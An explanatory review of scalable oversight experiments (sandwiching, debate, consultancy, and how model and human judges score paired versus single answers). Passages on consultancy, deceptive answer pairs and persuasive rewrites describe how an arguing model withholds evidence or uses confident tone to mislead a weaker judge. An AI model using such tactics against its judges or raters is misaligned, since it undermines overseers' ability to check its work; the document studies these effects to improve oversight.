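# Fixed answer options and open-ended judging in AI oversight experiments

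## How an oversight experiment works

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. The problem matters in practice because developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but when they can't, training rewards whatever sounds right to them.

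*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Others are beyond the person's own abilities, but success is easy to recognise. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. Scalable oversight concerns a third group of tasks, which the person can neither do nor check because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw in the answer too subtle. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who doesn't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, and so needs help from AI, quite possibly from copies of the system that wrote it.

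### The sandwiching design

Any method for helping such a reader is hard to evaluate, because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether the method worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed using a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model with the method's help, and the more capable group provides the standard for measuring how well the first group did. Cotra called this "sandwiching". In one of the post's examples, a model writes short functions that solve simple puzzles. Software engineers first train it to show what it can do, and then people who cannot code try to get the same performance out of it.

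*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a protocol. Its main rule is that the experts take no part until the end. The non-experts may not ask them anything or read anything they have written, because people who one day supervise a system that outperforms every expert will have no experts who can help them.

In these experiments, the *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides whether the stronger model's answer is right or good. The *ground truth* is the answer or grade that the experimenter treats as correct and uses to score the judge.

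Cotra had "fuzzy" tasks in mind, such as giving advice or summarising, where correctness can't be tested mechanically and has to be judged by humans. Most experiments since have used tasks with clear right answers. Because experts are expensive, Bowman and colleagues replaced them with an answer key, using a multiple-choice test and counting how often the judge picked the right answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replaced the human judges with weaker language models, which made it affordable to run nine tasks and about five million model calls. Researchers still do this with current models. In one of the pairings that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 judges the work of its successor, Opus 4.6.

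Sandwiching doesn't require an answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to product requirements documents, which tell developers what a piece of software should do. The non-expert, usually simulated, knew what website they wanted but not how to specify it. The score was the share of the intended requirements that the finished document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, free-form chat scored 0.503, and a system that broke the job into small decisions scored 0.670. Users of that system still worked mostly with fixed options, which it asked them to select or rank.

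### People and an unreliable chat model

Cotra's proposal was still untested when Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment at Anthropic, so they set out to learn whether sandwiching was workable at all. They used two question sets, MMLU and QuALITY, with four answer options per question. MMLU draws on practice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and its questions are hard to answer by skimming. Reading such a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they depended on the model, which had the whole text in its input.

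The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, weak by current standards. Participants could question it however they liked and reset the conversation, which was useful when they suspected its output included a confident but false claim. Then they chose an answer and stated their confidence. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
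|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%. People alone and the model alone happened to get the same score, 57.2%, and people using the model scored 18 points higher. Better prompting closed only part of that gap. So people were catching some of the model's mistakes, not just copying its answers, while the model supplied knowledge they lacked.

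These results come from eight people, though. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task and dropped one from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model at its best. Sandwiching requires participants to be weaker than the model they supervise. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the two also makes it harder to see when a model's help is useless. Unlike in a real oversight problem, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

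Confidence rose along with accuracy, and on MMLU participants became overconfident. They were 54% confident on average and right 57% of the time without the model, compared with 80% confident and right 75% of the time with it. On questions where the four-person vote indicated near certainty, its answer was wrong about one time in five. For a judge, this may be more worrying than the average overconfidence, because people are less likely to recheck a verdict when everyone is sure of it.

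The fixed options also helped participants. On MMLU, participants found it useful to put each of the four options to the model as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between, and look for inconsistencies. This technique requires a list of options. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. The model helped more with facts than with interpretation, where it tended to invent things. Bowman and colleagues listed the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among their reasons for not extending the result to more capable systems.

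Later attempts to get a human-AI team to outperform both the human and the AI alone have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind succeeded on fact-checking by using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's. They also found that people who saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict relied on it too much, while people who saw only search results and evidence trusted it more appropriately. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of material, including hard QuALITY questions. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and combining it with people raised that to 69.3%.

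In October 2026 Shi, Christ and colleagues reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that, across 3,957 items, panels of three people scored 62.5% and the AI model Sonnet scored 65.3%. Their mistakes differed enough that always picking the right one of the two would have given 78.0%. But a judge is needed on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and on those, people who saw three candidate answers from the model before deciding scored 20.6%, while people working unaided scored 36.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that this compares two conditions and does not establish that the help caused the drop.

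None of this repeats the free-form chat of 2022, so it doesn't overturn Bowman and colleagues' result. But it suggests that the large gain may have depended on a model that was only about as good as its users and made mistakes they could notice. MMLU is no longer suitable for sandwiching experiments with the strongest models. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), these models now routinely score above 90% on it, the level Bowman and colleagues assumed for a committee of experts.

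### Debate and consultancy

A judge using plain chat has to think of the right questions. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues first described debate as a zero-sum game in which both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements before the judge decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

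Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until neither side has a good reply left, rather than survey every destination and every argument.

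In the original form of debate, the debaters come up with their own answers, which may even be the same. Alice and Bob, for example, had no list of destinations to choose from. The experiments mostly dropped that freedom. Bowman's slides on debate research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe the judge's job as answering a two-choice question. Kenton and colleagues made such questions from multiple-choice tests by keeping the correct answer and one random wrong answer.

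To find out whether the second debater adds anything, researchers need a comparison with only one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer before a judge, who can question it. The experimenters chose the answer, and it was wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone system tries to convince a rater who cannot check what it says. A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, except that nobody has told the chatbot to defend a wrong answer.

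Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future models. The debaters had read a QuALITY story and the judges had not. Judges picked the correct answer out of two 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or deceiving, for the format to matter.

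### One function, two questions

A small example shows how much the form of the question matters. Suppose a model has written this Python function, which is meant to return the median (the middle value) of a list of numbers:

```
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    n = len(values)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return values[n // 2]
    return (values[n // 2 - 1] + values[n // 2]) / 2
```

An experimenter could ask the judge whether a median function should return 2 or 2.5 for the list [3, 1, 2, 4]. The sorted list is [1, 2, 3, 4], which has no single middle value. The usual convention, which the Python documentation's *statistics* page follows, is to average the middle two values, giving 2.5. The low median, also in the Python documentation, is the smaller of the two, giving 2. The person writing the question therefore has to choose a convention first, or the answer key is open to dispute.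 Under the usual convention, the ground truth is 2.5, which is what the function above returns.

The experimenter could instead show the judge the function and ask whether it is fit for use. The judge then has to consider what happens with an empty list. This function crashes with an error about list positions, while Python's own version raises an error meant for bad statistical data. The second line causes a less obvious problem because `sort()` rearranges the list it receives, whereas `sorted()` builds a new one, as Dalke and Hettinger explain in *Sorting HOW TO*. A program that passes in a week of temperatures, Monday to Sunday, will get the correct median, but the temperatures will no longer be in order of day. Sorting the whole list is also more work than finding the middle, which doesn't matter for four numbers but might for a hundred million. A colleague who has to maintain the code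 may also find the last line hard to read. Two competent programmers could agree on all of these points and still disagree about whether the function should pass.

Fixed options make the experiment easier to run in three ways. First, the judge only has to find 2.5 more plausible than 2, without deciding how good is good enough. Second, the debaters have positions to defend, one arguing for 2 and the other for 2.5, whereas "fit for use" has no specific rival answer. Third, the experimenter can score the judge exactly, because the judge either picked 2.5 or didn't. In the open-ended case, it is unclear what mark to give a judge who spots the empty-list crash but misses the reordering.

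An experiment can lack any one of these and still have the others. If the judge sees only the answer 2.5 and has to say whether it is right, there is no choice between answers, but the scoring is just as exact. If the judge has to say which of two complete median functions is better, there is a choice, and each debater has a side to take, but there may be no answer key.

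## Choosing between two answers and judging one alone

Judging whether the median of [3, 1, 2, 4] is 2 or 2.5 is easier than seeing only 2.5 and having to accept or reject it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, predicts how much easier the choice should be.

### Two impressions or one

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone out on a foggy night who has to decide whether a person is approaching. The sound of footsteps and the vague outline in the fog combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies, so an empty street sometimes gives stronger evidence of a person than an occupied one.

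A judge's impression of an answer can be treated in the same way. Suppose impressions of wrong answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and impressions of right answers follow the same curve moved up by a distance d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Then d′ measures how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. At d′ = 0 they look the same to the judge, and at d′ = 3 the two curves hardly overlap.

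A judge who sees one answer needs a threshold, t, and accepts the answer if the impression is above it. The judge then rejects a wrong answer with probability Φ(t) and accepts a right one with probability Φ(d′ − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If half the answers are right, the best threshold is midway between the two means, at d′/2, and the judge is correct with probability Φ(d′/2), which is about 69% when d′ = 1.

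A judge who sees both answers forms an impression of each and picks the answer with the higher one. The choice is correct when the right answer's impression minus the wrong answer's is above zero. This difference has mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The judge is therefore correct with probability Φ(d′/√2). For d′ = 1, that is Φ(0.71), or about 76%.

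So a judge with the same ability to tell right from wrong scores seven points higher when choosing between two answers than when judging one alone. To reach 76% on single answers, the judge would need a d′ of 1.41. A judge with d′ = 2 would score 92% on choices and 84% on single answers.

These formulas assume that the two impressions are independent and equally variable. Either assumption could be false for a language model, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a version of the theory in which the two curves have different widths. The exact percentages matter less than the fact that only judging a single answer requires a threshold.

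### Thresholds and base rates

A judge scores 69% only with the best possible threshold. A very lenient judge with the same d′ of 1 but a threshold of −1 accepts 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so it is correct only 57% of the time. A very strict judge, with a threshold of 2, also scores 57% because it rejects nearly everything. In a two-way choice, all three judges score 76%, because leniency raises both impressions equally and doesn't change which is higher.

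Two-option questions are convenient for an experimenter, but a score on them can't show how a judge would handle answers one at a time. Landy proves that two-choice accuracy equals the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. This measures how well the judge could do across all thresholds, but not which threshold the judge would use. That choice matters in work that needs a verdict on how good a single output is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the examples of marking against a rubric, educational feedback and the reward models used in training.

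Model judges do change their thresholds, and for poor reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. The models read customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed any error, and then had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its work.

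With no such account, the judges rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With the most detailed accounts, they rejected 100% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ stayed roughly between 2.3 and 2.7, so the judges could still tell good from bad but had become more suspicious. By the formulas above, a judge with a d′ of 2.4 would score about 89% with a well-placed threshold and about 96% in a two-way choice.

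Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they were about. Adding labels cut false alarms sharply, but three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew longer. The rejection rates of the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed.

The reliability of a single verdict also depends on how common errors are. In a two-option experiment, half the answers shown are wrong by design. Suppose instead that 10% of a model's outputs are flawed, and that the judge with d′ = 1 keeps the midway threshold, catching 69% of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejecting 31% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge rejects 69 of the 100 flawed ones and 279 of the 900 sound ones, so only 69 of the 348 rejections, about one in five, are correct.

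The judge roughly halves the share of flawed outputs, from 10% overall to about 5% among the 652 it accepts. But it is right only 69% of the time, and someone who accepted every output without reading it would be right 90% of the time.

A judge who wanted only to be right as often as possible should therefore be much more lenient. In Landy's formula, the best threshold shifts by the natural logarithm of the odds, divided by d′. The odds here are nine to one in favour of a sound output, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so the threshold drops from 0.5 to −1.7. The judge then rejects four or five of the 100 flawed outputs and about three of the sound ones. This judge is right 90.1% of the time but is hardly better than no judge for someone who wants to find flaws.

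The difference in harm between the two errors moves the threshold back. For an airport baggage screener, a false alarm leads to an annoying search, while a missed bomb may destroy a plane. If accepting a flawed output is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, this difference exactly cancels the odds and the best threshold is 0.5 again. Four undeserved rejections for every deserved one are then worth accepting. Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, though, and Landy notes that people place their thresholds badly when one of the two cases is rare.

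### Elimination

When exactly one of two options is right, a judge can establish one by refuting the other. Suppose a judge must decide whether the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2 or 2.5. The judge has forgotten how to calculate a median but remembers that as many values should lie below it as above it. One value lies below 2 and two lie above it, so the judge can rule out 2 and choose 2.5 without calculating the median.

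A judge who sees only 2.5 can run the same test. Two values lie below 2.5 and two lie above it, so it passes, but 2.7 would pass as well. Passing one test rarely proves an answer right, although failing one is enough to reject it. A judge choosing between two answers therefore needs only one decisive fact against the wrong one, which is also what an honest debater would look for. This depends on the experimenter's guarantee that one option is right. If offered 2 and 2.7, the same judge would confidently pick 2.7.

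A second answer also helps the judge find errors, because if two solutions disagree at some step, at least one of them is probably wrong there. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) illustrates this with two solutions to a counting problem, one of which miscounts rotations. A judge reading that solution alone might miss the error, but it stands out when the two counting methods are side by side. The formulas above omit this benefit because they assume that seeing a second answer doesn't change the judge's impression of the first.

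Both advantages shrink as the list of options grows. With m options, the impression of the right answer has to beat m − 1 wrong ones. If the right answer makes an impression x, each wrong one falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do with probability Φ(x) raised to the power m − 1. Averaging this over the possible values of x gives the judge's accuracy. For d′ = 1:

| Number of options | Accuracy from guessing (%) | Accuracy with d′ = 1 (%) |
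|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 76 |
| 3 | 33 | 63 |
| 4 | 25 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 34 |

The judge is equally able in every row, so scores from experiments with different numbers of options can't be compared directly. Unaided people in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues scored 57.2% on four-option MMLU questions. If the three wrong options were equally tempting and people's impressions of the options were independent, the same people would score about 77% with only one wrong option to reject. Elimination also helps less on a longer list, because refuting one option out of ten leaves nine. An essay or a program has no list of options, and refuting one possible version gives the judge almost no information about the version being judged.

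### Separate grades and direct comparison

Researchers who study model judges rarely compare a two-way choice with an accept-or-reject verdict. More often they have the judge grade two outputs separately, treat the higher-graded one as its preference, and then ask the same judge to compare the two directly. In theory, these methods should agree, because subtracting one grade from the other should give the same result as comparing the answers. Any difference must therefore come from something the theory leaves out.

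One cause is that judges give coarse grades. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers to chatbot users' questions from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades. In 7,000 pairs of answers, the separate grades tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparison produced a tie 3.9% of the time. With each tie counted as half right, separate grading agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time and direct comparison 80.6%.

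Most of that gain came from breaking ties. On the 3,662 pairs where the grades tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often detect differences in quality that its grades didn't show. But when Landesberg gave the judge four candidates and a fixed budget of text, comparing every pair did worse than grading each answer once.

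The same pattern appears in code. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 5,352 pairs from programming tasks. In the part on writing new code, one program in each pair passed all the tests and the other failed at least one. The researchers dropped any problem for which they had only correct or only incorrect programs, so every pair had a right answer. When model judges graded these programs one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, graded the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in 7%, and tied on the rest. When asked to choose between the two programs, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

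Ties may not be the whole explanation. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own solutions to coding and maths problems from 1 to 10, either alone or in pairs. Rating in pairs picked out correct solutions up to 10 percentage points more often, even though the scale was the same. The researchers argue that a model grading one solution has nothing to anchor the scale, so the threshold described above shifts between answers, and a 7 for one solution may not mean the same as a 7 for another.

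Newer models gain less from direct comparison on some tasks. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash on ranking news items by people's emotional ratings of them. GPT-5.4's direct comparisons agreed with the human ratings 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points more often than its separate grades did. For Gemini, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points.

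The benefit can also depend on what the judge is assessing. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), judges assessed two traits of written advice. Comparative judgements matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, against 63% to 69% for separate grades. But separate grades were already more reliable for overall quality than for those traits.

### Order, length and style

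Landy reports that people making a two-way choice often lean towards the first or second option. Psychologists still often call this kind of choice "bias-free", because nobody can lean towards saying yes. Models often favour one position too. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the order of the two programs, some judges' accuracy changed by as much as 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 tended to favour whichever program came second, and Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least affected. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), an earlier study of software tasks, also found that judges often contradicted themselves when the order was reversed.

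Order bias lowers accuracy less than you might expect from these figures, provided the experimenter varies the order. Suppose a judge with d′ = 1 adds half a standard deviation to its impression of whichever answer comes first. Its accuracy is then 86% when the right answer comes first and 64% when it comes second. The average is about 75%, one percentage point below an unbiased judge's accuracy. The bias becomes serious when the right answer is always in the same position, or when the two answers are so close in quality that position decides the result.

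*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined close pairs of this kind. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and also graded every answer 50 times. The grades differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average, but the judges still picked winners. About 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair, and on some pairs the verdicts split almost evenly. The sample is small, and the rate would probably be lower on ordinary material because Yagubyan chose pairs that were hard to separate. A forced choice produces a winner even when the difference is negligible, and the verdict alone doesn't show how small the difference was.

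Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove a bias towards length or style, because those are features of the answers themselves. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers on which a judge had stated a preference. They told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or mistakes. The rewriting reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences inferred from separate grades.

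The separate grades held steady when the tone changed, but they still reflected real differences in quality. When Tripathi and colleagues used answers that were equally good by design, separate grades tied in 85% to 93% of cases, against 2% to 7% for direct comparison. They also tested pairs in which one answer was known to be worse because it broke one or more formatting instructions, and both methods could identify the better answer. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate grading kept its accuracy.

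Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether judges do better choosing between two answers or judging one alone depends on if the wrong answer is built to look good. They tested both methods on ordinary chatbot answers and on a deceptive set, in which one answer in each pair looks polished but fails to do what the user asked. All the judges are now old models.

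| Agreement with human labels (%) | Ordinary pairs, separate grades | Ordinary pairs, direct comparison | Deceptive pairs, separate grades | Deceptive pairs, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |

On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared the answers directly. The stronger GPT-4o lost only two points, which suggests that the problem is worst for weak judges, the kind that oversight experiments are meant to help. The researchers read 100 wrong verdicts by hand, and in 64 of them the judge's explanation correctly described the flaw in the bad answer before the judge chose it.

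Jeong and colleagues compare this to a job interview in which one candidate for an engineering post speaks more fluently and the other has better technical skills. When the two are seen side by side, the difference in fluency is hard to ignore. Comparison makes differences stand out whether or not they matter, so the format that exposes a miscounted rotation can also lead a judge to give too much weight to a confident tone. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tested models that judge recorded speech, one judge graded a clip nearly the same with or without a second of silence added at each end, but when it heard both versions, it almost always preferred the one without the added silence.

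Jeong and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both methods by having the judge write an assessment of each answer separately before choosing between them. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 68.0% to 78.1%, matching its score when it graded the answers separately. On the ordinary pairs, it lowered its score from 67.2% to 64.1%.

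## What a judge scores without the evidence

Guessing on two-option questions gives an expected score of 50%. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses this as the baseline for both debate and consultancy. But a judge who knows nothing about the particular case can often do better. Suppose the question is whether the median temperature in London over one week in April was 11°C or 41°C. A judge who hasn't seen the readings will still pick 11°C, because London never reaches 41°C in April. If a debate persuades the judge of 11°C, it hasn't improved the judge's answer.

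A *blind judge* sees the question and the options, but neither the source material nor any argument. Its score is a better baseline than 50% because it includes whatever the judge can work out from general knowledge and the wording of the options. The two baselines can differ a lot. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan tested a judge built on Claude 2 on 500 two-option questions about stories it couldn't read. The judge was right 67.2% of the time without any arguments and 73.1% of the time with one opening statement for each answer. The statements therefore raised accuracy by about six points, whereas measuring from 50% would put the gain at 23.

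Radhakrishnan then trained the debaters to persuade and the judge to find the right answer. The judge's accuracy rose to 77.7%. A blind judge trained on the same questions stayed at 67.0%, so the gain over the blind judge grew to about 11 points.

### How QuALITY creates a gap

Radhakrishnan's questions came from QuALITY, as do those in most debate experiments that hide a text from the judge. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to read long texts and write ten four-option questions about each. Most of the texts were science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s.

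Two groups of crowdworkers then tested every question. Five people read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the story and five more seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole story with no time limit, answered the question, reported whether it had one clear answer, and named the most tempting wrong option. Pang and colleagues kept a question if most of these careful readers agreed on the answer and found the question clear. If most of the skimmers got it wrong, the question also went into a hard subset and its writer earned a bonus. The hard subset holds about half of the 6,737 questions. When new readers answered a sample of the questions with no time limit, their majority vote was right on 93.5% of the sample and 89.1% of the hard questions in it.

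The skimming test also removes some questions that a blind judge could guess. A skimmer who finds nothing in 40 seconds will probably pick the most plausible option, and if that works for most skimmers, the question is left out of the hard subset. But the test doesn't remove them all. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained to answer without the story scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard subset, where guessing would give 25%. Adding relevant excerpts from the story raised its overall score to only 55.4%.

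Researchers turn QuALITY into an oversight experiment by letting the debaters read the story and hiding it from the judge. This makes the debaters experts even if they and the judge are copies of the same model. They can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text so the judge knows those are real. The debate is meant to close the gap between the blind judge's score and the score of someone who has read the story.

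### From null results to large gains

The first two experiments let judges see the story briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one, with one to three quotations in support. Crowdworkers acting as judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, using the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. On questions whose wrong option had tempted both skimmers and careful readers, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help further, and judges scored 71.7%. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

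Nobody in that experiment pointed out the flaws in the other side's argument. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Judges now had five minutes and could abstain. With the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. Adding arguments changed these figures to 72.8% and 20.4%, and adding counter-arguments as well changed them to 72.2% and 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

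Leaving out abstentions, these judges were right 81% of the time before they saw any argument. If careful readers would have scored about 94%, as they did on QuALITY as a whole, the arguments could have added at most 12 or 13 points. So these experiments measured what arguments add to skimming and well-chosen quotations, which is a harder test than comparing debate with no evidence.

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. Their debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could end the debate at any point and lost 0.05 of a point for each extra round. By the end of a debate, judges had seen 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's ten-point advantage. In about half of the consultancies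 that judges got wrong, a consultant defending the wrong answer had withheld the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to quote.

Michael and colleagues had no separate group of blind judges, but they asked each judge before the debate began how likely each answer was to be right. In 91% of debates, the judge's probabilities were between 45% and 55%. This shows that the judges thought they knew almost nothing about which answer was right, but they could still have scored above 50%, because someone who leans only slightly towards one answer may lean the right way more than half the time.

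Consultancy also looks much worse by the judges' final probabilities than by its 74% accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus the penalty for extra rounds. A judge who answers "50-50" immediately scores log₂(0.5), or −1. Human debates averaged −0.89 and human consultancies −1.24, and the penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering "50-50" at the start, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

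When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in that experiment, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) restored the advantage by using models that argued better. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one most likely to persuade a model judge. They used only questions that every careful reader but fewer than half of the skimmers had answered correctly, and they paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one.

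| Accuracy (%) | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| With the story | At least 89 (estimate) | 92.5 |

Debate added 28 points to the blind score for both human and model judges. The model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The human blind score is the least certain figure in the table because Khan and colleagues measured it on 24 questions, separate from the 47 used for the other human scores. If all the judges had guessed one of those 24 questions correctly, instead of half of them, the score would have been two points higher.

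### The share of the gap recovered

To compare experiments with different blind scores, researchers calculate how much of the available gap a protocol closes:

share recovered = (protocol − blind) / (informed − blind)

Here "informed" is the accuracy of a judge who has the evidence. If people who had read the story would have scored 100%, debate recovered (88 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 70% of the gap for Khan and colleagues' human judges. Consultancy recovered 18 of the 40 points, or 45%. With a zero point of 50% instead of 60%, the shares would have been 76% and 56%. A zero point that is too low overstates the share recovered by both protocols, and the overstatement is larger for the weaker one.

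The share of points that debate recovers also depends on the ceiling. Careful readers don't score 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as the lowest plausible score for people who had read the story, and with that ceiling debate recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97%. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for their similar questions, which would give 86%. The human result could therefore be between 70% and 97%, depending on the human ceiling, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. The model judge's result is more certain because they measured all three of its scores. Its share was 62%, and about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions.

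Easy distractors raise the blind score and leave less room for any protocol to help. Suppose some questions have a wrong answer that everyone rejects as implausible, like 41°C for London in April. On the rest, a blind judge guesses and scores 50%, and debate raises accuracy to 80%.

| Questions with an easy distractor (%) | Blind score (%) | Score with debate (%) | Gain (points) | Share recovered (%) |
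|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | 88 | 18 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 96 | 6 | 60 |

Debate is equally useful on the hard questions in every row, but the gain falls from 30 points to six. The share of the gap recovered stays the same, which is the reason for using that measure. But the share becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If chance raised the debate score by two points, the share would rise by four percentage points in the first row and by 20 in the last.

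The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two model judges' blind scores. Radhakrishnan chose questions at random, and the blind judge scored about 67%. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions, and their blind judge scored 48%. The judges were also different models, which may account for some of the difference. If researchers filter too much and keep only questions whose wrong answer looks better than the right one, blind judges will score below 50%, and part of debate's gain will come from correcting an impression that the researchers selected for.

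### Answering without the question

Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the options from three sets of four-option questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers gave them each question with the right answer repeated as all four options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models did little or no better than if they had always chosen the most common letter, so memorisation did not explain the earlier results.

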